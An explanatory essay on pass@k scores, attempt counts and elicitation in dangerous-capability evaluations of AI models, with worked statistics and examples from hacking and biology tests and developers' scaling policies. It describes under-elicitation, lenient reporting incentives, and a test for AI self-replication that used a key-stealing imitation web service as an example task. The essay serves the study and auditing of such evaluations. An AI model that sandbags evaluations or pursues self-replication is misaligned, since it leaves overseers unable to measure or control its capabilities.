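# Pass@k curves and attempt counts as public evidence of how hard evaluators tried

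## Repeated attempts and the outsider's problem

The leading AI developers test their models for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests are usually called dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers publish the results alongside the model in a model report, which some call a system card and others a model card. For most people outside the company, that report is the main evidence of what the model can do.

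Many of these tests consist of tasks that a model either completes or does not, and evaluators often let the model try each task several times. They then publish a summary of the results. A common one is pass@k (read "pass at k"), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the tasks. A pass@k curve plots that probability against k, from one attempt up to the number the evaluators ran. These figures describe the model, but they also give some information about the testing. All else being equal, a developer that gave the model one attempt at each task has tested it less thoroughly than one that gave it a hundred. People disagree about how far outsiders can rely on that information.

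### Why the same model passes and then fails

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software running it draws one roughly in proportion to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different text on different runs. Evaluators can turn the randomness down, but small numerical differences in the hardware may still change which token is chosen when the top candidates have nearly equal probabilities.

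Repeated attempts at a short factual question may differ only in wording. Differences matter far more in a long task, because everything the model has written so far becomes part of the input for what it writes next. In a "capture the flag" hacking exercise, for example, evaluators hide a secret string, the flag, on a practice machine, and the model has to break in and submit it. The model works through a harness (also called a scaffold), software that passes its commands to a terminal, returns the output and ends the run when the budget of time or tokens runs out. In one run, the model happens to open a configuration file early on and finds a password in it. In another, the same model starts guessing logins and uses up the budget before looking anywhere else.

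Small chances of error also compound over many steps. Suppose the exercise takes 45 steps, the model makes the right choice at each step with probability 0.95, and any wrong choice makes the attempt fail. The chance of success is then 0.95^45, or about 10%. This simplifies things, since models notice and repair many of their own mistakes, but it shows how a model that is competent at every step can still fail most of the time.

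If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, an evaluator who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail. With ten independent tries, the chance of seeing only failures falls to about 35%. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a method from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, recommends running each evaluation multiple times for this reason.

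### One exercise, ten attempts

An attempt is one independent run of the model on a task, starting with a clean copy of the practice machine and no memory of earlier runs. Evaluators also call it a sample, a trial, a seed or a rollout. If a model submits six wrong flags and then the right one in a single run, it has made one attempt, which is successful if the rules allow repeated submissions.

Let n be the number of attempts the evaluators ran on a task, c the number that succeeded, and k the number of attempts the score allows the model. Suppose the evaluators run the hacking exercise ten times and the model solves it once, so that n = 10 and c = 1. Pass@1 is then 10%, the chance that an attempt picked at random from the ten is the successful one. Pass@5 is 50%, because a random five of the ten include the success half the time, and pass@10 is 100%. With more than one success, calculating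 pass@k takes a short formula. All of these scores are estimates from ten runs, and another ten might well have produced no successes, or three.

The number of attempts a score allows the model, k, is easy to confuse with n, the number the evaluator ran on each task. An evaluator can run ten attempts per task and publish only pass@1. The extra nine make the estimate steadier without giving the model any more chances, and readers can't tell from the label "pass@1" that they took place. The usual method of estimating pass@10 requires at least ten attempts per task, but the evaluator may have run fifty.

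Best-of-n is another way to summarize the same attempts. The model makes n attempts, and a scorer chooses one of them to count. In the hacking exercise the scorer can be perfect, because the practice machine accepts only the right flag, so best-of-10 equals pass@10. A written laboratory protocol has no such check, so the scorer may pick a worse attempt over a better one.

In a majority vote, written consensus@n or maj@n, the evaluators collect n answers and grade only the most common one. If three of the nine failed runs submitted the same decoy string and the other six ended without an answer, the decoy beats the true flag by three votes to one and the model fails. The same ten runs can therefore be accurately reported as 10% (pass@1), 100% (pass@10) or zero (maj@10).

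### What a low score leaves open

In a test like this, a success is more informative than a failure. If the model breaks into the practice machine once, and not through a flaw in the exercise, then it has the ability. If it fails ten times, it may lack the ability, the evaluators may have done a poor job of drawing it out, or the model's safeguards may have held it back and nobody tried seriously to get around them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that readers of model reports often cannot tell which of these explanations applies.

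The ambiguity is most harmful when a developer makes a rule-out claim, a statement that test results show a dangerous capability to be absent. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, the test is easier than real laboratory work, and the evaluators declare in advance that a model scoring below 60% lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. This reasoning is sound if the score reflects what the model can do. If a better prompt would have raised the score from 55% to 75%, the conclusion would no longer hold, and readers could not tell this from the score alone.

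Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the main techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up a task, tools such as a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and harnesses that let a model refine its work or several copies criticise one another. Fine-tuning, which is further training on similar tasks, is another technique. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

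Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model's score below what a capable user could obtain. No evaluator can try everything, so a test only needs to elicit as much from the model as the people the developer is worried about could. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025 edition), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match the capabilities of likely misusers.

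An outsider who wanted to check this would ask for the prompts, the harness, any fine-tuning data and the transcripts of failed runs. Developers mostly withhold these, partly for good reasons. A prompt that reliably gets a model to plan an attack is useful to an attacker. The forum essay *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* weighs that danger against the benefits of publishing evaluation methods, mainly that outsiders can see whether the tests are any good. Publishing could also help competitors, because a harness that improves a model's performance on hacking exercises may well improve it on ordinary software work, which is what the company sells. McCaslin and colleagues accept both reasons. They designed their standard not to force companies to reveal hazardous details or proprietary methods, and they suggest that a developer show sensitive material to an independent body, such as a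 government institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

A less flattering reason is also possible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) is an earlier edition of the same index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on safety. It observes that developers control both the design of these tests and what the public learns about them. An alarming result can delay a product, so a developer has an incentive to choose lenient conditions or to report less than it found. The institute adds that companies may cite the danger of spreading harmful information to limit transparency, especially in biology. An outside reader can't tell a justified redaction from a convenient one. The outsider's problem is that the reader has a low score, two or three incompatible explanations for it, and no access to the material that would decide between them.

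### The attempt count as a stand-in

Most of these objections don't apply to the number of attempts. Publishing "ten attempts per exercise" gives an attacker nothing to copy and reveals very little to a rival company. The evaluators already have the figure, and reporting it takes half a line. Even a full pass@k curve needs only the counts n and c for each task, which the developer can publish without describing the tasks. McCaslin and colleagues, who were careful about what they asked companies to disclose, include the number of evaluation runs in their standard, and they accept that a developer who reports a best-of-n score has already disclosed it.

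Attempts also take computing time and money. Fifty long runs by a hacking agent take roughly fifty times as much as one, so the attempt count is a crude measure of part of the effort. The count also matters because someone trying to break into a network with an AI model can usually start again after a failure. Critics of company testing have objected to single-attempt scores because real users can retry or pick the best of several outputs. On this view, a lone pass@1 figure is a warning sign, because a developer that skimped on the easiest form of elicitation may have skimped on the harder forms too. That inference is a shaky guess about developers' habits, since a team with a fixed budget might sensibly spend it on one long, well-equipped attempt per task instead of thirty short ones.

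Raters already collect these figures. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index has an indicator called "Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations", with a table of what each company disclosed. The institute treats three things as evidence: sampling settings such as pass@n and best-of-n; tooling such as internet access or a harness; and the model versions tested, including versions without safety training and versions fine-tuned for the task. Attempt counts and tools share the first row.

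The indicator is defined as a measure of disclosure, so a company that openly reported one attempt per task would satisfy the first item as well as a company that reported thirty. In explaining why the indicator matters, however, the institute treats a transparent and well-resourced approach to elicitation as a sign of real commitment to finding risks. It is inferring how hard a company worked from what the company publishes. It is hard to say how much this inference affects the grades, because the panellists grade a whole domain at once, and elicitation is one of six indicators under risk assessment.

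The December 2025 edition redefined the indicator as how clearly a company explains its elicitation strategy, but still recorded pass@k settings and parallel attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) keeps the indicator, and its notes on cyber tests sometimes give both k and n, such as one company's pass@12 score from 16 rollouts.

A different rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), looks at companies' written safety policies. One criterion is whether a company justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. This is closer to what an outsider wants to know, but a policy only describes what a company intends to do. An accurate attempt count describes something the company did. However, the count usually comes from the developer too, so a reader who distrusts the rest of a model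 report has no special reason to trust the count.

### Enough attempts, and good ones

People arguing about testing effort tend to conflate whether the evaluators made enough attempts with whether each attempt was a good one, with suitable tools, a sensible prompt, an adequate budget and a model that was not refusing to take part.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to keep them apart. A measured rate of harmful behaviour, Kaur argues, is never a property of the model alone. It depends on the model together with the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it is not. After n independent attempts that all fail, the odds that the model is dangerous shrink by the factor

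[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The number of attempts appears only in the exponent, and the quality of each attempt is inside the bracket, in the gap between q₁ and q₀.

To apply the formula to the hacking exercise, assume that a harmless model never solves it, so q₀ is zero. If a dangerous model with a plain harness solves it in 10% of attempts, ten straight failures cut the odds of danger to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of their original value. If a better harness raises that success rate to 50%, two failures cut the odds to 25% of their original value, so two failures with the better harness are stronger evidence than ten with the plain one. If the evaluators left out a tool needed to solve the exercise, q₁ is also zero and the bracket equals one. Even a thousand failures would then leave the odds unchanged, although that many attempts would look impressive in a model report.

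## Computing pass@k from the attempts that were run

A reader who knows the number of attempts (n) and successes (c) on every task can recompute any published pass@k score up to k = n. Researchers introduced the formula for programming tests in 2021 and still use it for agents. It is easy to misuse, and some misuses shift a score by tens of percentage points.

### From k attempts to n

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to let the model try each task k times and count the tasks it solves at least once. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits this method to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which presented a system that turns line-by-line pseudocode into C++ programs. *SPoC* reported the "success rate at B", the share of problems for which the system found an acceptable program within B trials. This is less similar to the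 pass@k method than that credit suggests, because the trials were not independent. The system tried candidate programs from the most probable down and stopped at the first one that passed the public tests. With a budget of 100 trials it solved 44.7% of problems, compared with roughly 25% for the top candidate alone.

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, a language model fine-tuned on public code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem came with unit tests, short programs that check whether a solution works. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100, a jump whose size surprised the researchers. The figures are now of historical interest because frontier models have saturated HumanEval, according to Klu's *humaneval benchmark* page.

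Running exactly k attempts per task gives an estimate of pass@k that is right on average but noisy, because each task contributes a single yes or no however large k is. Chen and colleagues instead ran n = 200 attempts per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) applies the same method to agents, with k up to 128.

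### Counting subsets

Take again the hacking exercise with ten attempts and one success. To estimate pass@5, consider every way of picking five of the ten attempts and find the share of those picks that include the success. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible picks. A pick misses the success only if all five attempts come from the nine failures, which can happen in C(9, 5) = 126 ways. Half the picks therefore contain the success, and the estimate is 0.50. For any n, c and k, the same count gives

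pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k attempts failed, every pick must contain a success and the estimate is 1.

The numbers in this formula grow quickly. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and calculating with numbers of that size can introduce errors. Chen and colleagues therefore published code for an equivalent product:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(n − c + 1)).

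The probability of missing every success is a product with one factor for each success. A random pick of k attempts misses the first success with probability 1 − k/n. If it does, all k picks come from the other n − 1 attempts, so it misses the second with probability 1 − k/(n − 1), and so on. Three successes in 200 attempts give a pass@100 of 1 − 0.500 × 0.497 × 0.495, or about 88%. With a single success, the formula reduces to k/n, so the estimated curve for that task is a straight line.

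The estimator is unbiased, meaning that if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, the average of their estimates would approach the true pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k attempts in a group chosen before the run fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the group contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the true pass@k. The estimator scores every possible group of k attempts, giving 1 if the group contains a success and 0 if it does not, and averages the scores. Each score has an expected value equal to the true pass@k, so their average does too. The groups overlap heavily, which affects how much the average varies but not its expected value.

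The proof requires k to be no greater than n, because k attempts cannot be drawn from a smaller set. Walder and Karkhanis also show that no unbiased estimator exists when k exceeds n. The expected value of anything calculated from c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the true pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the two cannot agree for every p. A pass@100 score calculated from 50 attempts is therefore a forecast that relies on an added assumption about how success rates behave.

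### The tempting shortcut

A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, substitutes the observed success rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the hacking exercise, the observed rate is 0.1, and the two methods soon diverge as k increases. The last two columns of the table show averages over many repetitions of the ten-attempt test, assuming the model's true success rate is 10%.

| k | Estimator, one success in ten | Plug-in, one success in ten | Estimator, long-run average | Plug-in, long-run average |
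|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

If the true rate is 10%, the true pass@10 is 65%. The estimator averages 65% over many repetitions and the plug-in only 49%, even though on this one result the plug-in gives exactly 65% and the estimator gives 100%. In about 35% of repetitions the evaluators see no successes, and both methods give zero. The estimator gives 100% in all the other repetitions, which brings its average up to 65%. The plug-in gives 65% after one success and 89% after two, which is too low to offset the zeros.

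Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is two or more, because the function is concave and climbs steeply at first, then flattens. An observed rate that is too low therefore lowers the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. Chen and colleagues found that this underestimate had not fully disappeared even when n was more than five times k.

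The plug-in's bias shrinks as n grows, so when two reports use the same k, the same model appears more capable in the report whose evaluators ran more attempts. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects the plug-in for having excessive variance. That is the wrong objection, since Chen and colleagues note that the unbiased estimator can have slightly higher variance than the plug-in.

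### When k equals n

At k = n, the only possible pick is the full set of attempts, so the estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt solved it and 0 otherwise. The average over tasks is the share solved at least once. This result accurately describes the attempts that were run, but as an estimate of what another n attempts would produce, it is as noisy as the method Chen and colleagues set out to replace.

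*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the exact variance of the estimator, which shows how much extra attempts reduce the estimate's spread. For a task with a true success rate of 10%, the true pass@10 is 0.65, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.48 with ten attempts, 0.29 with twenty and 0.17 with fifty.

Researchers follow different rules of thumb for how many attempts to run for a given k. The QuestA experiments use at least twice as many attempts as k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of a different type of language model, used 32 attempts for k up to 16 with one model and 128 for k up to 32 with another. The pass@12 score that the Future of Life Institute recorded came from 16 rollouts, a lower ratio of attempts to k than in either study. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* also gives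 a bound on the standard error that an outsider can calculate without seeing any success counts. It is the square root of the estimator's variance divided by the number of tasks, assuming that every task has the success rate at which that variance is largest. For pass@10 on 40 exercises, the bound gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points either way with ten attempts per exercise and about 10 points with twenty.

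When a model never succeeds in n attempts, the pass@k estimate is zero for every k up to n. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the error bar can then mislead. Their variance formula depends on the true success rate, which evaluators have to replace with the observed one. If the observed rate is zero, the calculated standard error is also zero, so a reader sees "0% ± 0%" whether the model failed three times or three hundred. The model may still have a real chance of success, and evaluators need a separate calculation to find which success rates the failures can rule out.

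### Average last

A published pass@k usually covers a set of tasks, so the evaluators should calculate it for each task and then average the results. Pooling the attempts from all tasks and applying the formula to the overall success rate usually gives a higher number.

Suppose a suite has four exercises, and the model solves three of them 20% of the time each and the fourth 80% of the time. Average pass@1 is 35%. Pooling the exercises by putting that average into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives a pass@5 of 88%. The correct method is to compute pass@5 for each exercise and then average the results. The three harder exercises each have a pass@5 of 67% and the easy one almost 100%, for an average of 75%. Pooling gives a higher figure because it treats every exercise as equally hard, when extra attempts add little on an exercise that the model already solves most of the time.

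Putting Codex's single-attempt score of 28.8% into the formula with k = 100 gives a solve rate of essentially 100%, but Codex solved 70.2% of the problems. The formula overestimates because HumanEval's problems vary widely in difficulty. Among three that Chen and colleagues show as examples, a single attempt succeeds 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts have only a 39% chance of producing a solution.

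### Few attempts or few tasks

An average over tasks is uncertain for two reasons. Each task's success rate comes from a limited number of attempts, and the tasks themselves are a limited sample of the things people might ask a model to do. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. For pass@1 with M tasks and n attempts at each,

variance = (variance of true success rates between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nM).

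Running more attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates the effect of more attempts for a test whose tasks have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

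A common mistake is to count every attempt as a separate piece of evidence. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for performance on tasks of this kind is 7.3 points. Running more attempts per task keeps shrinking the incorrect figure towards zero, even though there are still only 20 tasks.

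The uncertainty that matters depends on what the developer claims. Running enough attempts can make an estimate of the share of these 40 exercises the model solves as precise as anyone likes. But if the claim is about the model's ability to break into networks, the 40 exercises are only a sample, and much would remain unknown even if we knew the model's exact success rate on each. The variance formula also assumes that the exercises were drawn at random from a wider set. Evaluators often pick them by hand, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra attempts cannot fix an unrepresentative selection.

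### Intervals and prior beliefs

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that evaluators should rank models with a Bayesian method instead of pass@k. The method starts with a prior, a distribution describing which success rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. Evaluators then report the average of the updated distribution with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, the method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy.

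They compared the methods on mathematics competitions, with 80 trials per question, and counted how many trials each method needed before its ranking of 11 models settled into the final order. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, the Bayesian score took about 44 trials on average and the best pass@k variant about 70. On the 2025 Brown University contest, the figures were 27 and 49. This comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian score, because the final order was itself the order by average accuracy over all 80 trials, and a pass@8 ranking can differ from it just because it measures something else. The broader warning about noise holds up better. In a simulation with 30 questions, it took about 199 trials per question to separate two simulated models, with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, at 95% confidence.

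Dangerous-capability evaluations are rarely meant to rank models, but intervals are useful there too. Scorio, the software library that accompanies the paper, applies the same approach to pass@k. With a uniform prior, one success in ten attempts gives a 95% credible interval of roughly 2% to 41% for the single-attempt success rate, and 21% to above 99% for pass@10. The standard estimator gives 100% for pass@10 on the same data, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell how wide the range is.

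The choice of prior matters most when successes are scarce. After ten straight failures, a uniform prior still gives an average pass@10 of 48%, because it assumes at the start that a 90% success rate is as likely as a 1% one. A prior with more weight on low success rates would give a much lower figure from the same ten runs. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, estimate the prior from the success rates across all the tasks. Their method is meant for cases where attempts are few and successes rare. It works best when the tasks are similar, because it pulls the estimate for an unusually hard or easy task towards those for the other tasks.

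### Temperature

The attempts also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how the software draws each token. Raising it gives less probable tokens more of a chance, so the attempts vary more. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. With one attempt, it is best to take the model's most likely answer, but with a hundred, variety helps because only one attempt has to be correct and repeating a wrong answer doesn't improve the chances.

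The exact temperatures come from a small 2021 model, and there is no reason to expect them to carry over to other models. But because the best temperature depends on k, evaluators who tune the settings for pass@1 and then compute pass@100 from the same runs may understate what a persistent user would get. If they instead pick the best temperature for each k, the curve combines different sets of attempts, and a reader can't reproduce it from one pair of counts per task.

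*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sampling settings can matter when n and k are fixed. The paper re-examined a technique that gives a model hints before it attempts a mathematics problem. The original study reported that hints beat plain repetition, but it sampled at temperature 0.8 and drew only from the few most probable tokens that together made up half the total probability. Labiad and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.0 and the cut-off to 95%, took 100 attempts per problem and calculated pass@50. The technique then did slightly worse than plain repetition in 24 of 25 combinations of models. Much of its earlier advantage had come from comparing it with a baseline whose attempts were too similar to each other.

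### What breaks the formula

The estimator assumes that the evaluators fixed n in advance, ran n independent attempts under the same conditions and counted all of them. Attempts are not independent if nobody resets the practice machine between them and the second attempt uses access that the first left open. They are also not independent if the software stores the model's responses and reuses them, so ten recorded attempts may be one attempt copied ten times.

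*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder version in tests of coding agents, where the scoring software counts the unit tests in a single run as if they were separate attempts. An agent that passes four of ten unit tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.98, and one that passes two of five gets 1.00, although neither has produced a working program. In the paper's benchmark of simulated agents, this error gave scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while applying the formula to complete runs gave scores between zero and about 0.12. Because the agents were simulated, the result shows how large the error can be but is little evidence of how often benchmark builders make it.

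Mixing prompts can make the standard formula inaccurate. Suppose evaluators split ten attempts equally between two prompts, one of which always works and one of which never does. A user who tries each prompt once is certain to succeed, so pass@2 for that strategy is 100%. The standard formula gives 78% for five successes in ten, because it includes pairs in which both attempts use the bad prompt. Labiad and colleagues correct the formula by calculating the chance of failure separately for each prompt and multiplying the results. They also show that the standard formula gives too low an estimate in this situation, and that the two versions agree at k = n.

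Stopping at the first success saves money but biases the score upwards, because every solved task has exactly one success and tasks solved early by luck have few attempts. If the true success rate is 10% and the evaluators stop at the first success or after ten attempts, dividing each task's successes by its attempts gives an average pass@1 of about 24%. The share of tasks solved within ten attempts is still a valid pass@10. If the evaluators also record which attempt succeeded first, the share of tasks solved by attempt k is a valid, if noisy, estimate of pass@k for the rest of the curve.

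Dropping failed runs also inflates the score. Suppose four of the nine failures in the hacking exercise ran out of time and the evaluators leave them out as incomplete. That leaves one success in six runs instead of ten, which raises pass@1 from 10% to 17% and pass@5 from 50% to 83%. Running out of time is a failure under the rules of the exercise, so those runs belong in n. But if a run ended because the practice machine crashed, the evaluators should exclude or repeat it. Counting it as a failure lowers the score, which in a dangerous-capability evaluation is more worrying than inflating it because the model looks safer than it is.

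## Choosing how many attempts should count

The same runs can give a low score or a high one, depending on k. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model succeeded in 59% of its attempts at a set of ten multi-stage hacking simulations, and solved nine of the ten at least once. The first figure applies to an attacker who gets one attempt, while the second is closer to what an attacker could achieve with several. Evaluators who choose k are therefore making a claim about how many attempts an attacker would get, and they should be able to defend it.

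### What an attacker can do after a failure

Extra attempts help an attacker who can retry after failing and can tell when an attempt has worked. Even then, the attacker may run out of money or get caught.

Someone looking for flaws in widely used software can download the program and attack their own copy as often as they like, and nobody sees the failures. Anthropic did this to OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, using its Claude Mythos Preview model. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the most serious flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. If no other run found it, the model's pass@1 for that flaw was about 0.1%, which many reports would round to zero.

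A finished exploit is fairly easy to judge, because it either takes control of the test machine or doesn't, but unfinished work is harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes searches lasting several days in which the GPT-5.6 Sol model found promising crashes in well-defended software but never built a complete attack. OpenAI attributes this more to the model's judgement about which crashes to pursue and how to exploit them than to the breadth of its search. More attempts of the same kind might mostly have produced more crashes.

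Breaking into a live, monitored network is different, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the operation for good with probability d. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the operation, its chance of eventually succeeding is 18%, so unlimited retries are not much better than a single try. If only one failure in a hundred ends the operation, the chance rises to 92%. The model's pass@10 on a practice machine would be 65% in both cases, because no defender is there to end the operation after a failure.

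In a laboratory, each retry can take weeks and use up scarce materials, and a failed experiment may reveal little about what went wrong. OpenAI argues that errors compound across the steps of a biology project, so a single unreliable step can make the whole project fail. The company therefore expects a real change in capability only once the success rate per step is fairly high. Retrying individual steps can offset some of this. If each step of a ten-step procedure succeeds half the time, the whole procedure works only 0.1% of the time. If the worker can check each step and repeat it once, the success rate per step rises to 75% and the procedure works about 6% of the time, which is still low but nearly sixty times better. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether the worker can check and repeat individual steps.

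A pass@k score at high k can be meaningless when the attacker cannot recognise a right answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, with four options each and an expert baseline of 80%. Random guessing would score 25% at pass@1 and about 94% at pass@10, which is above the expert baseline, but a novice who had collected all four options would still not know which one to follow. Evaluators should score a test like this on one answer per question, either the model's only attempt or its most common answer across several attempts.

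### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

The best-known argument for a high k is that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily to a much higher one. This argument, which has little to do with attackers retrying, appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, published in September 2023. The policy described a test for early signs that a model could survive and copy itself on the internet, using tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One example was to build a working imitation of Anthropic's own web service that stole users' access keys. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

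A single success matters for elicitation because it shows that the model can do every step of the task. The model still lacks consistency, which a better harness or further training might supply. Anthropic planned to spend up to about $1,000 per attempt, or $50,000 for ten attempts at each of its five example tasks. It also wanted a person to read the transcripts and work out why the model had failed, in case the testing was at fault.

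Later results give the argument mixed support. In the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed seven. But in Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-5.5 averaged 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 56% and GPT-6 Astra 52%, so a middling success rate can also stay about the same from one model to the next. Neither comparison tests Anthropic's claim directly, because these were new models and the claim was about easy improvements to an existing one.

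The one-in-ten rule is also imprecise. A task on which the model's true success rate is 10% passes only 65% of the time, and one at 3% still passes 26% of the time. Requiring the model to pass half the tasks helps. With five tasks, a model at 10% on every task would reach the threshold about 77% of the time, and a model at 3% about 12% of the time. False alarms would have been disruptive because, under the policy, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate whenever a model reached the threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

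By 2025 Anthropic was using averages instead. For its model report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic took 42 of the harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, and set the threshold at an average success rate (pass@1) above 50% over ten runs. The model solved an average of 9.65 problems over 20 attempts, or 23%. The tasks were different from those in 2023, but the threshold stayed at 50% while k fell from ten to one, and a lower k makes the same threshold much harder to cross.

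An outsider cannot tell from the average whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have crossed a 50% line at pass@10. It solved an average of 9.65 of the 42 problems per attempt, which makes 193 successes over 20 attempts. Pass@10 would be 24% if those successes were concentrated on as few problems as possible, and 97% if they were spread evenly over all 42.

A second test in the same report shows the effect on a single task. The model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and Anthropic set the threshold at success in 20% of trials. The model succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. Pass@10 for the same trials is 82%. The 13% success rate is above the level that the 2023 policy treated as a warning. The shortfall from 20% could also be chance, since a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed in 4 or fewer of 30 trials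 about a quarter of the time.

A critic of company testing objected to this change in 2025, pointing out that real users can retry and citing Anthropic's own explanation of the one-in-ten rule. The critic also thought one of Anthropic's thresholds was too high for a pass@1 score, but acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed.

Anthropic's use of pass@1 is defensible because the company wanted to know whether a model could reliably do most of an entry-level engineer's work, and an engineer who finishes one job in ten creates a lot of checking for everyone else. Whether retries help depends on how easy the results are to check, and software is often easy to check because programmers can write automatic tests. The 50% threshold is harder to defend. Under the 2023 policy, tests were supposed to raise the alarm somewhat before a model became dangerous. A model that fixes half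 of these problems on the first try is already doing a good part of the job, so a 50% threshold at pass@1 leaves less room for a warning.

The 2023 policy is no longer in force. Anthropic has revised it many times, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

### OpenAI's case for a single attempt

CVE-Bench tests whether models can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models three attempts at each of 34 challenges, with no source code and no description of the flaw, and reported pass@1. Its security experts considered these vulnerabilities fairly straightforward, so OpenAI wanted to know how consistently the models could find them. OpenAI argues that consistency makes an attack cheaper and may help an attacker evade systems that look for large numbers of attempts.

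The point about detection is sound for a single well-defended website whose code is private. It is weaker for software that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on a private copy until an exploit works and then use it once on a live site, whose defenders see one attempt. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise describes web attacks as more forgiving than other kinds of hacking, because attackers can test locally and failures have few consequences. It concludes that even a moderate success rate could be a real help to attackers. For off-the-shelf web software, Anthropic's argument is stronger than the one about detection.

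Detection is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who doesn't care which site they break into. Suppose they make one attempt at each of 1,000 similar sites, with a 5% success rate. They can expect about 50 break-ins, and no site receives more than one attempt. Pass@1 is the right score for this attacker, because multiplying it by the number of sites gives the expected number of break-ins. But the threshold has to be very low, since even a score of 5%, which looks reassuring, leads to that many break-ins. OpenAI's reasons justify reporting pass@1 but not treating a low score as safe.

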